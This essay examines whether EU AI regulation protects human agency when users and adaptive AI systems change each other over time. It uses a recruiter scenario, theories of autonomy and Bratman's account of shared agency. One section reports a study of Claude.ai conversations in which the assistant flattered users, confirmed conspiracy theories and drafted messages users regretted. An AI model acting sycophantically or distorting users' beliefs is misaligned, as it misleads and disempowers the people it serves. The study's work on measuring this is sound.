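# Human agency and adaptive AI: whether regulation can keep people in control of systems they work with over time

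## Human-centric regulation and AI that adapts to its users

Human-centric AI is the policy aim that artificial intelligence should serve people, respect their dignity and autonomy, and remain under human control. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, declares this as its aim, and a 2024 international treaty contains much the same idea. The aim is based on the concepts of agency and autonomy. Agency is a person's capacity to form intentions, act on them and affect what happens. Autonomy is governing oneself by one's own values and reasons.

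The AI Act works largely like product safety law, in which somebody checks a product against a list of requirements before people use it. This works for a product that stays the same, such as a toaster, but less well for an adaptive AI system, whose behaviour towards a user changes after release. People who work with such a system for months change too. This process, in which user and system each change in response to the other, is called co-adaptation. Both may be quite different a year after the release check, and it is unclear whether fixed legal duties can still protect human agency then.

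### Where the aim comes from

The European wording goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group set up by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The group published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), the group then consulted stakeholders, met representatives of the member states and delivered a revised text in March 2019. The final version came out on 8 April, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) reported in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

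"Human agency and oversight" is one of the seven principles in those guidelines. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, a page from a European research project on technology, law and ethics, quotes the group's explanation that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making", including by supporting the user's agency and allowing human oversight. The principle combines these two demands, but they are separate, since a person can gain agency from a system that nobody oversees, and her own abilities can shrink even while she dutifully oversees a system.

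The guidelines were not binding, but five years later EU legislators carried their language into the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Most of it went into the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain a law's reasons and help courts interpret it but impose no duties of their own. Under recital 6, AI "should serve as a tool for people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. Recital 27 repeats the seven principles and explains the one on agency as meaning that people should develop and use AI as "a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy", and should be able to control and oversee it. Both recitals describe AI as a tool, and ordinary tools do not adapt to their owners over time.

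Recital 27's principle on social and environmental well-being also includes "monitoring and assessing the long-term impacts on the individual", alongside those on society and democracy. So the expert group did consider slow effects on a person. But the recital describes the principles as non-binding, and the European Union left them to inform design "when possible" and to serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

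The binding part of the Act has less detail on human-centric AI. The *Article 1* page of the European Commission's online edition lists the law's purposes: improving the internal market, promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, supporting innovation, and strongly protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 3, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 3* page, defines 68 terms, but neither "human-centric" nor "human agency" is among them. In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission describes a human-centric approach as one that ensures AI applications comply with fundamental rights legislation, which is much narrower than recital 27. On this reading, an application could count as human-centric even if its user steadily became less capable, as long as nobody's rights suffered.

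The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 7 is titled "Human dignity and individual autonomy" in the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). The convention therefore covers autonomy in a dedicated article, whereas the AI Act mentions it in a recital. However, the convention addresses states and leaves them to act through their own law. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly article, presents the treaty's principles as guidance for developing human rights standards. Such guidance is useful to courts in the long term but offers little help to a software company deciding what to measure in the coming months.

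### Who has duties, and from when

The AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider is whoever builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then releases it or brings it into use under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. In the European Commission's example, a company that develops a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that uses it is the deployer. The deployer is usually an organisation, so an employee who works with the system all day is neither provider nor deployer. When someone uses a chatbot at home, there is no deployer between that person and the company that made it.

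High-risk systems face the strictest requirements short of a ban. An AI system can be high-risk because it falls under EU product legislation listed in Annex I of the Act, as some medical software does, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies. Most AI systems are not high-risk. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among others.

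None of these requirements applies yet. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. That July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule; CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, had missed an August 2025 deadline. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

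Nobody can therefore yet observe how the high-risk rules affect people's agency, so any judgement has to rest on the text of the rules and on studies of people who worked with AI when these rules did not apply.

### A recruiter and her assistant

Suppose a recruiter at a mid-sized company starts using an AI screening assistant in January 2028, the month it first comes to market. The assistant reads applications, scores each candidate against the job description, proposes a shortlist with brief reasons, and answers questions in a chat window. She can overrule any score. She works with it for eighteen months, until the end of June 2029. Her employer is the deployer, and the software company is the provider.

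The assistant is a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance describes a nearly identical product, a ranking tool whose users keep the discretion to "review, override, or supplement" its recommendations, and still classes it as high-risk because its rankings and scores are a primary input to the decision. A program that only organises CVs in a searchable database would be exempt. The guidance also describes background-check software whose output heavily influences who advances, even though human review is formally part of the process. The Commission thus already accepts that software may have most of the influence over a decision even when people have the right to overrule it.

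Over the eighteen months, the assistant can change for the recruiter in four ways. The quickest happens within a single conversation. A language model generates each reply from the text it has been given, including whatever the user has typed so far. If she remarks one morning that the last three hires from consulting firms left within a year, the summaries she gets that afternoon in the same conversation may treat a consulting background as a warning sign. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, have not changed, and a new conversation starts without the remark.

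Stored memory removes that limit. The software saves notes on the user or on past exchanges, searches them when a new conversation starts, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The model's parameters still do not change, but a remark the user made in January can now affect a shortlist in November, when she may have forgotten making it.

Further training on feedback does change the model's parameters. Each time the recruiter advances a candidate, rejects one or reorders the list, she records a preference. The provider can collect these records and train the model to produce more outputs like those users accepted. If all customers share one model, the choices of recruiters at other companies will influence the list she sees. If her company has its own version, the model will tend to repeat the company's past choices, including the poor ones.

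Product updates can also change the system for reasons unrelated to anything she did. The provider may switch to a newer model, rewrite the standing instructions sent to the model with every request, raise the score that counts as a "high fit", or redesign the page so that seeing the reasons for a score takes an extra click. In the tenth month, for example, she might find five names on the shortlist instead of the usual ten.

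The Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and in recital 12 the European Union links this to self-learning capabilities that let a system change during use. Further training during use clearly fits that description. Stored memory is a debatable case, because it changes the system's behaviour but not the trained model. An update that the provider's engineers write and ship is hardly self-learning. These distinctions make little difference to the recruiter, because in each case the assistant treats the same application differently from before.

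Meanwhile she changes too. In the first weeks she reads every CV next to its score. The scores nearly always look sensible, so she comes to trust them and checks fewer. By the fourth month she routinely opens only the shortlist. She used to look through the reject pile for good candidates with odd career histories, and now she gets little practice at spotting them. After a year of reading the CVs the assistant ranks highest, her own idea of a strong applicant may have drifted towards them.

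Trust, habits, skills and preferences change in different ways. One embarrassing mistake can quickly damage trust. A habit may outlast the trust that produced it, particularly in a busy week. A skill takes practice to rebuild, and the assistant has removed that practice. A changed preference is probably the hardest to notice, because her standards for judging it would have changed too. But the assistant's reasons might also teach her something, or draw her attention to the sort of applicant she used to skip. Evidence is needed to tell which outcome is more common.

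### The feedback loop

When the two sets of changes influence each other, they form a loop. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines coevolution as a process in which "humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other". Co-adaptation is the same process at the scale of one user and one system. The paper mainly discusses recommenders, the algorithms that suggest posts, products or routes. Users' choices produce data, which a company uses to train the recommender. The recommender's suggestions influence what users choose next, and those choices go into the next round of training. In the recruiter's case, the suggestions are shortlists and the choices are interview invitations.

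Pedreschi and colleagues grant that people have always shaped their technologies and taken advice from librarians and friends. They argue that AI has magnified five features of this relationship: pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity. Traceability and speed matter most for regulation. The platform records what it suggested and what the person did, and its owner can retrain the system with little or no human oversight, so a feedback loop that once took a publisher a season can now take one night.

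A simulation by Ensign and colleagues, which Pedreschi and colleagues discuss, shows how such a loop can go wrong without anyone intending it. An algorithm sends police officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers find crime where they are, their reports go back into the algorithm, and the algorithm keeps sending officers to the same districts. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical record. Recruitment has a similar weakness, because a candidate with a low score doesn't get the interview that could reveal the score was wrong. A recruiter can always retrieve a rejected CV, so the analogy holds only to the extent that she has stopped doing so.

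Design can change loops of this kind. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes further patrols of a district less likely as reports from it come in. In a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues, also in the review, a recommender with perfect accuracy made users' interests degenerate quickly, while some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items together slowed the process. The finding about accuracy ought to worry regulators, because accuracy is among the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and did not protect users in Jiang's model.

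The account by Pedreschi and colleagues is good evidence that feedback loops exist and can drift, but it does not establish whether an individual professional loses an ability she needs. They report that only a handful of studies follow the loop. Most data sets record what users chose at one moment and omit the recommendations they had seen before, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. Pedreschi and colleagues call for data that track the recommendations, the reactions and the retraining in each cycle of the loop, but the companies hold nearly all such data. The account also covers only one of the recruiter's four routes, retraining on choices, and it concerns whole populations of users.

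Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, goes further and argues that humans and AI both change, so coexistence requires governing both, which obedience rules for a static machine cannot do. In his simulations, too little and too much governance both led to bad outcomes, including domination and stifled development. The simulations are based on equations he chose and use no data on actual users, so they show that the idea is coherent but not whether it is true.

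### Why compliance might not be enough

The worry about the present rules comes down to an argument in five steps.

1. The law aims to preserve human agency.
2. It relies mainly on requirements that providers settle before release.
3. In long use, system and user change each other.
4. Some of these changes weaken the capacities that agency needs.
5. The requirements neither detect nor correct this weakening.

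Therefore compliance with the law does not ensure that people keep their agency.

The conclusion is modest, since one realistic case of lost agency despite full compliance with the AI Act is enough to establish it. It would be true even if most users came to no harm and the Act did a great deal of good. For policy, though, a rare case matters much less than a common one, so it is important how often the weakening in step 4 occurs, even though the argument needs only one case.

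A defender of the Act could object to step 1. The binding text protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and agency appears by name only in a recital, so perhaps the Act was never meant to guarantee it. That is a fair reading of Article 1, but the problem remains. The rules on recruitment software exist largely to protect applicants from discrimination and other unfair treatment, and they depend on someone in the recruiter's position noticing when the assistant misjudges an applicant. If she can no longer do that, applicants lose a protection that the Act is meant to give them, whatever one thinks about her own agency.

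Step 2 depends on the word "mainly". Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must identify the human oversight measures before release, including those the deployer will carry out. But the European Commission also points out that providers remain responsible for a system throughout its life and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and that deployers must monitor the system in operation and act on the risks they find.

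The third step is the easiest of the remaining steps to accept, at least in the weak form that some users and some systems affect each other. The fourth is an empirical claim, and it needs more support than the observation that people stop doing what a machine does for them. They may lose nothing worth keeping, as when a recruiter no longer sorts applications by postcode.

The remaining step, step 5, is the one the argument most depends on. The Act plainly requires people to monitor the system after release, but it is much less clear whether it requires anyone to monitor the person using it. Suppose that an auditor visits the recruiter's company in June 2029. The assistant is as accurate as it was at release, the override button works, and the logs are complete. They also show that the recruiter has not overruled a score since the previous autumn. Perhaps the scores have given her no reason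 to, or perhaps she can no longer tell when they are wrong. The logs would look the same in both cases, so the auditor would have to test the recruiter to find out.

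## What human agency is and how it can be lost

An auditor testing the recruiter for a loss of agency would first have to decide what counts as one. Agency is different from autonomy. A person can have one without the other, and a rule that protects one may not protect the other. Writers on AI often treat them as the same thing. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, lists "agency/autonomy" as a single area of risk.

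### Agency, autonomy, control and well-being

A person has agency if they can form intentions and act on them with some effect. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that also includes informed choices and "meaningful control". The simpler definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether a person with agency is also well informed, in control or better off.

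Autonomy depends on whether the values and reasons that guide a person are their own. A salesman who has fully absorbed his employer's targets has plenty of agency, since he makes plans, carries them out and gets results, but he is autonomous only if those targets are really his. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes this personal autonomy from moral autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. A person can therefore be personally autonomous and still behave badly.

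Control is power over a particular thing. The recruiter controls the shortlist as long as her override works, but if she no longer forms her own view of the applicants, she has no intention to carry out with it. Well-being is how well a person's life goes. Handing work to a machine may improve it, and someone can use her agency to leave a comfortable job and regret it for years. A survey showing that users are satisfied is therefore weak evidence about their agency.

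In a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes autonomy in a single decision, in a domain such as work, and over a whole life. The same distinctions apply to agency. The recruiter might overrule one score and still have almost no influence on whom her company hires that year.

Viberg and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of education researchers in 2025, add that agency emerges from relations between people, technologies and institutions. This plausibly explains where agency comes from, but a law has to protect somebody who can lodge a complaint, which a network of relations cannot do. The participants also debated whether efficiency gained from AI must reduce human reflection. It need not, because a teacher who lets software write routine feedback could spend the time saved helping students use that feedback.

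### Endorsing one's own desires

On procedural accounts of autonomy, whether a person is autonomous depends on how she relates to her desires or came to have them, whatever those desires are. The best known account comes from Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

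Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, who can meaningfully say that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act. For Frankfurt, a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Later versions of his account require her to identify with that desire wholeheartedly. The account fits many people's experience of their phones, which they pick up while wishing they didn't want to.

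Critics asked what makes the second-order desire her own. If the answer is a third-order desire, the same question applies to that desire, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt replied first that a decisive commitment ends the series, and later that it is enough for the person to be satisfied with her motives, without "restlessness or resistance". The later reply stops the regress but makes his account more vulnerable to an objection about manipulation. If a hypnotist implants a desire together with wholehearted approval of it, the victim feels no restlessness, so she is autonomous on Frankfurt's account.

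John Christman answered by looking at the desire's history. In his early version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. In his later version, the test is whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it, which she need not actually do. Alienation means judging the desire negatively or reacting to it with negative emotion. The hypnotist's victim would presumably be appalled to learn where her desire came from, so the desire fails the test.

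Paul Benson objected to Christman's test with the case of an eighteen-year-old student. She does well and has many friends, but she feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money on it. The norm that her worth depends on her appearance is so deeply ingrained that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had watched it form. The test would then count her desire to have that look as her own, which seems wrong to many philosophers.

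His defenders have two replies. Christman requires adequate reflection, so they can argue that a norm which has taken over the student's standards has made her reflection inadequate. But someone then has to decide what counts as adequate. They can also reply that a theory of autonomy should allow people to want foolish things. If only good desires can be autonomous, self-rule turns into doing what is right, and officials get an excuse to interfere. Marilyn Friedman, who also holds a procedural view, softens this position by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. She thinks a woman who chooses a subservient role out of her deepest commitments passes the threshold for autonomy, but has less of it than a woman who rejects such norms.

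### Relational accounts

Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected a different family of views in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Relational theorists deny that an autonomous person must be self-sufficient and stress that families, cultures and institutions form people's identities. Some make only the causal claim that relationships help or hinder the development of skills such as critical reflection. Others hold that certain social conditions are part of autonomy itself.

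Marina Oshana defends a strong version of the latter view, on which an autonomous person must have actual power over the important matters in her life. She applies it to the Deferential Wife, the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a woman who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and rarely forms interests of her own. Since the wife seems wholehearted about this, she would count as autonomous on Frankfurt's view, but Oshana thinks she lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be.

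The main objection is that this is disrespectful and invites paternalism. A competent woman has explained what matters to her, and a philosopher tells her that she does not govern herself. Christman adds that Oshana's view dismisses people who live under crushing oppression and still make plans and hold commitments of their own. Some relational theorists reply that judging someone non-autonomous is not in itself disrespectful. The judgment also need not justify overruling her, since the remedy could be to give her more options.

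Mackenzie accepts that Oshana's position is too strong and proposes to split autonomy into three dimensions:

- **Self-determination** is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out choices that matter to one's life.
- **Self-governance** is having the skills to make choices that fit one's identity and values as they have developed over time.
- **Self-authorisation** is regarding oneself as entitled to do both. It involves being answerable for one's reasons, having self-respect and self-trust, and living among people who recognise one's standing to decide.

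The recruiter's override button is part of her self-determination, and her ability to recognise a good applicant is part of her self-governance. She could keep both and still lose self-authorisation. For example, she might see that a score is wrong but leave it because she assumes that the assistant must know something she doesn't. A test of her skill at reading CVs would not detect this.

Splitting autonomy into dimensions raises questions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about how the dimensions interact, whether any of them is necessary or sufficient, and whether a person who satisfies only one could be fully autonomous. Mackenzie replies that people use the concept for different purposes, so no single set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits them all. A doctor asking for consent to an operation needs to assess the patient's autonomy in one decision, while someone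 studying oppression needs to consider a person's life as a whole. *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory of autonomy* lists seven conditions across the three dimensions and explains that any assessment must consider the context. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, finds the relational approach valuable although many of its internal disputes remain unresolved. Regulators have less room to leave such disputes unresolved because they must eventually decide whether a product breaks a rule.

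### Three users

A consultant might knowingly hand her whole calendar to an AI assistant. She has read how it works and told it her priorities, and it now decides whom she meets, when she exercises and which evenings she has free. Frankfurt would count her as autonomous if she is wholehearted about the arrangement, and so would Christman, since she understood it when she set it up. Oshana might hesitate, because the assistant controls so much of the consultant's daily life. But the consultant can take back control at any time, and unlike the Deferential Wife, she has plans of her own.

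It is harder to say whether a choice made in January still covers what happens two years later. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, argues that deference can be autonomous if the person shows enough competence and authorisation at its "inception and / or its continuation". That wording leaves open whether meeting these conditions at the start is enough. If the consultant hasn't seen her brother since March and can explain this only by saying that the calendar had no room, she is no longer answering for how she spends her time. Andrea Westlund, on whose work Mackenzie draws, treats the readiness to answer for one's commitments as the core of autonomy. On this view, the consultant may have lost autonomy that her original consent cannot restore.

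Suppose a man has asked an assistant for something to read every week for two years. He used to like long historical novels, but the suggestions drifted towards short thrillers, which he finished more often. He now loves thrillers and finds his old favourites dull. Frankfurt would see no problem, since the man is happy with his taste. Christman would ask how he would react if he knew how that taste had developed, including the provider's interest in books that keep him subscribed. On this test, his taste is authentic unless he would feel cheated. But two years of thrillers may have turned him into someone who would not mind, which is Benson's objection again.

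Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has unconsciously adjusted it to the options available. The standard example is Jon Elster's fox, who decides he doesn't want the grapes after finding that he can't reach them. The reader's case differs somewhat, because he could always have found historical novels, even after they stopped appearing on his list. A friend who lent him thrillers would also have changed his taste, and nobody would think that made him less autonomous. We can at least use Mackenzie's account to ask whether he still has a good range of books in front of him and whether he can imagine enjoying something else. Theorists who judge autonomy by the content of preferences would probably find nothing wrong, since thrillers are harmless.

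Finally, a woman with severe paralysis writes, speaks and runs her flat through an AI system that predicts words from her eye movements. Without it she can do almost none of this. On both procedural accounts she is autonomous, because her values and desires are her own. She would still be autonomous on those accounts the day after the company that runs the system shut it down, even though she would have lost most of her agency. Oshana's emphasis on actual power captures that loss, but it also makes her autonomy look doubtful while the system is working, because the company holds so much power over her daily life.

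Mackenzie avoids this result. She argues that because people are vulnerable and dependent to varying degrees, no condition of autonomy may rule out dependence. On this view, the woman's system is part of the support that makes self-government possible. The woman's autonomy depends on whether she can correct the system and whether others accept its words as hers. If fixing a wrong prediction takes a minute, she will sometimes let a nearly right sentence stand.

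These disagreements lead to quite different rules:

| Account | What a regulator would protect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Wholehearted consent and an easy way to withdraw it | A system that changes what its users want passes the test |
| Christman | Access to the history of a system's suggestions and the reasons for them | Users may accept a history that has changed their standards |
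| Oshana | Actual power over important matters, whatever users say they want | Officials may restrict a system that a disabled user needs |
| Mackenzie | Options, skills, self-trust and recognition, judged in context | The rule gives no clear answer when these conflict |

Mackenzie's account fits the three users best because it explains why one person's dependence is harmless and another's is not. It is also the hardest to write into law, because a provider can design a consent screen before release but cannot know which books will be missing from a reader's list two years later, or whether a consultant will still be able to account for her evenings. Everything in the table except consent at the start requires someone to check again during use.

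### Measuring disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made the first large-scale attempt to measure something close to a loss of agency in real conversations with an AI assistant. They used 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

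Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. She might have the facts right but come under pressure, without noticing, to put economic needs before the environment. Or she might see and value the forest correctly but run short of time and let the assistant draft a public comment that misstates her position.

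In this last version she could still have written the comment herself. Sharma and colleagues accept this because their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. They also point out that someone can act effectively on values that aren't her own, as the salesman perhaps does, so disempowerment is not the same as reduced agency. Their emphasis on authentic values is close to Christman's view, but they separately require accurate beliefs.

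They also distinguish disempowerment from deference. Children rightly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give up authority. Deference disempowers someone only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions against her values, so the consultant's handover would not in itself be disempowering. Similarly, deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine does the work, matters on this definition only when a person needs the skill to see the world accurately, to sense what she values or to act on it. People who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS have lost nothing that matters in this sense. The recruiter's ability to spot a misjudged applicant is probably a skill that does matter.

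A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, whether or not the doctor abuses that control. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three axes. On the belief axis, for example, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.

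Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one axis, against less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. Distorted beliefs came mostly from sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Outright fabrication was uncommon. Users generally asked the assistant to tell them whether they were right, who was to blame or what to text back, and they seldom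 objected to the answer.

In a smaller number of conversations, users' own words suggested that the harm had already happened. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual belief distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations. Some users had ended relationships or confronted people because of conspiracy theories the assistant had confirmed. Others had sent partners or relatives messages it had drafted and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", which Frankfurt's unwilling addict might also say about taking the drug.

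To see whether users minded, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three axes. Ratings were also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users had acted or made judgments against their own values, probably because the signs of this often include regret. So users tended to rate harmful conversations highly unless they had noticed the harm.

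This is a problem for regulators who hope user satisfaction will reveal a loss of agency, and for companies that train on it. But the ratings cover whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest made little difference to how common such answers were. The standard training signal was therefore less harmful than the raw ratings might suggest, but it didn't protect users either.

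The severity ratings are only approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, where "moderate" is within one level of everything except "none". The classifier was supposed to find users who treated the AI as their master, but it also flagged some who had ordered the AI to call them master. The sample covers one week of one company's consumer product, so it provides little evidence about a recruiter at work.

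A more basic problem is that Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation on its own. They could not see whether a user sent the message, what came of it, or whether she later regretted it without telling the chatbot, so they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. They found no actual distortion of value judgments in the main sample, but they don't take this as evidence that there was none, since people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before noticing. They also expect single instances to compound, and suggest that disempowered users at work could contribute to the gradual loss of collective human influence that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025.

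This limit matters for all three users. The paralysed woman would probably score as severely reliant, a category for people who cannot function without AI. Sharma and colleagues treat reliance only as a risk factor, but a regulator who used their categories as a checklist could easily mistake her for a victim. The consultant's conversations would be flagged or not depending on how personal the decisions in her calendar were, not on whether she could still answer for them. The reader would not be flagged at all, because each week's transcript would contain a polite request and a reasonable suggestion. His change of taste would be visible only to someone who read two years of transcripts in order.

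## Tool or partner: whether people collaborate with AI

Shah (2025) argues in *Oil and Water* that we should stop forcing the idea of collaboration on AI. Technology companies encourage the idea, and Shah lists "copilot", "teammate" and "collaborative partner" among their names for AI. The man who drifted from historical novels to thrillers never decided to change his taste, and probably nobody at the software company decided it for him, so it is tempting to say that he and the assistant did it together.

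Calling an AI a tool or a partner affects who has to answer for the result. If the recruiter's AI assistant is a tool, a bad shortlist is the fault of whoever made it, bought it or used it carelessly. If it is a partner, some of the fault seems to belong to the assistant, which cannot pay damages or be fired.

### What acting together requires

Acting together is more than doing the same thing in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered around a park all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers might make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, but only the dancers are acting together. Searle attributes the difference to what the people in each group intend.

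Computer scientists who want to build cooperative machines have often borrowed from another philosopher, Michael Bratman, who described "shared cooperative activity" in 1992. Cila (2022) explains the three features of this activity in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, using the example of two flatmates, John and Bob, who clean their living room.

- **Mutual responsiveness:** each adjusts to what the other intends and does, knowing that the other is trying to do the same. John finishes dusting before Bob starts vacuuming.
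- **Commitment to the joint activity:** each intends that they clean the room together, and makes a new plan if something goes wrong. Their reasons may differ. John wants a clean home, while Bob hopes to find a lost earphone.
- **Commitment to mutual support:** each is ready to help the other do his part, for example by lifting the sofa.

Each must also intend that their detailed plans fit together. If John insists on ecological cleaning products and Bob secretly pours chemicals into the bucket, the room gets clean, but they have not cleaned it together in Bratman's sense. Both must also know about these intentions, which must be largely out in the open, as Bratman (2022) puts it in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*. He offers his conditions there as sufficient for acting together but doesn't argue that they are necessary, so a pair that fails them might still be acting together in some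 other way.

### An AI agent against Bratman's three features

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses most of them itself. Suppose the provider turns the recruiter's AI assistant into an agent. She asks it to fill a vacancy for an accountant, and it ranks the applicants, writes to them, books interviews and reports back.

The agent is very responsive. If the recruiter blocks out Thursday, it moves the interviews, and if she mentions that the new accountant must start in May, it asks candidates about their notice periods. But Bratman distinguishes responsiveness in action from "prepackaged cooperation", in which people agree on a plan and then do their parts without further contact. Handing an agent a brief and coming back an hour later looks more like prepackaged cooperation. The responsiveness also has to be mutual, and the recruiter may be the one who falls short, since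 by her fourth month she was opening only the shortlist.

Commitment is harder to judge, because it seems to require that the agent has intentions. Bratman identifies intentions by their role in planning. When we intend to do something, we look for ways to do it, rule out incompatible options and tend not to reconsider without new information. He also allows that different psychological mechanisms could play this role. An agent that looks for another room when the first is taken, and won't double-book a candidate, has something that plays part of it, whether or not the agent is conscious. However, its commitment is only as stable as its instructions, which the provider can rewrite overnight. We wouldn't call Bob committed to the cleaning if a stranger could change his mind by phone without John knowing.

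Judged by its behaviour, the agent does well on mutual support. It notices that the recruiter has forgotten to send the salary range and drafts the message for her. She helps it too, by correcting a misunderstanding or supplying a missing document. As Hoffman (2003) explains in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, Bratman requires only a willingness to help in some relevant circumstances. An agent can meet that requirement. But people who help each other consider what they would have to give up. John might decide that he can't spare an extra hour for the windows, whereas the agent loses no free time by helping.

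A present-day agent therefore comes fairly close to meeting Bratman's conditions, though it is weakest on commitment. The bigger obstacle is that the company behind the agent may not be open about its aims. If the man's assistant suggested thrillers partly because people who finish books keep paying, and he didn't know this, then his plans and the provider's fitted together no better than John's and Bob's plans for the bucket.

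Bratman (2008) also limits his account to cases without unequal authority, such as a duet, and leaves out an orchestra that follows a conductor. The recruiter gives the agent orders, so he did not set out to explain cases like theirs. They may still be collaborating, since managers and their staff surely do.

Margaret Gilbert holds the more demanding view that people who act together have made a joint commitment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that such a commitment entitles each partner to rebuke the other for not doing their part. The recruiter can rebuke the agent, and it will apologise, but the apology does not mean that anyone has accepted responsibility. Bratman replies that obligations are not essential, since a string quartet of Ayn Rand fans who insist that they owe each other nothing could still play together. That may be true of quartets, but Gilbert's condition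 matters more for a rejected applicant, who needs somebody who has to answer the complaint.

### Symbiosis and the extended mind

The idea of partnership with computers is much older than today's agents. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that brains and computers would soon be coupled so tightly that the partnership would think "as no human brain has ever thought". He distinguished this partnership from machines that merely extend a person. He expected people to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, and computers to do the routine work that prepares the way for insights and decisions.

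By this standard, a partnership can go wrong even if the computer does everything well. Scoring an applicant is an evaluation, which Licklider reserved for people, and the recruiter's assistant scored applicants from its first day. If her idea of a strong candidate has drifted towards its rankings, the assistant has begun to influence the criteria as well. A law based on Licklider's division would specify which decisions people must make, and someone would have to check whether people still make them.

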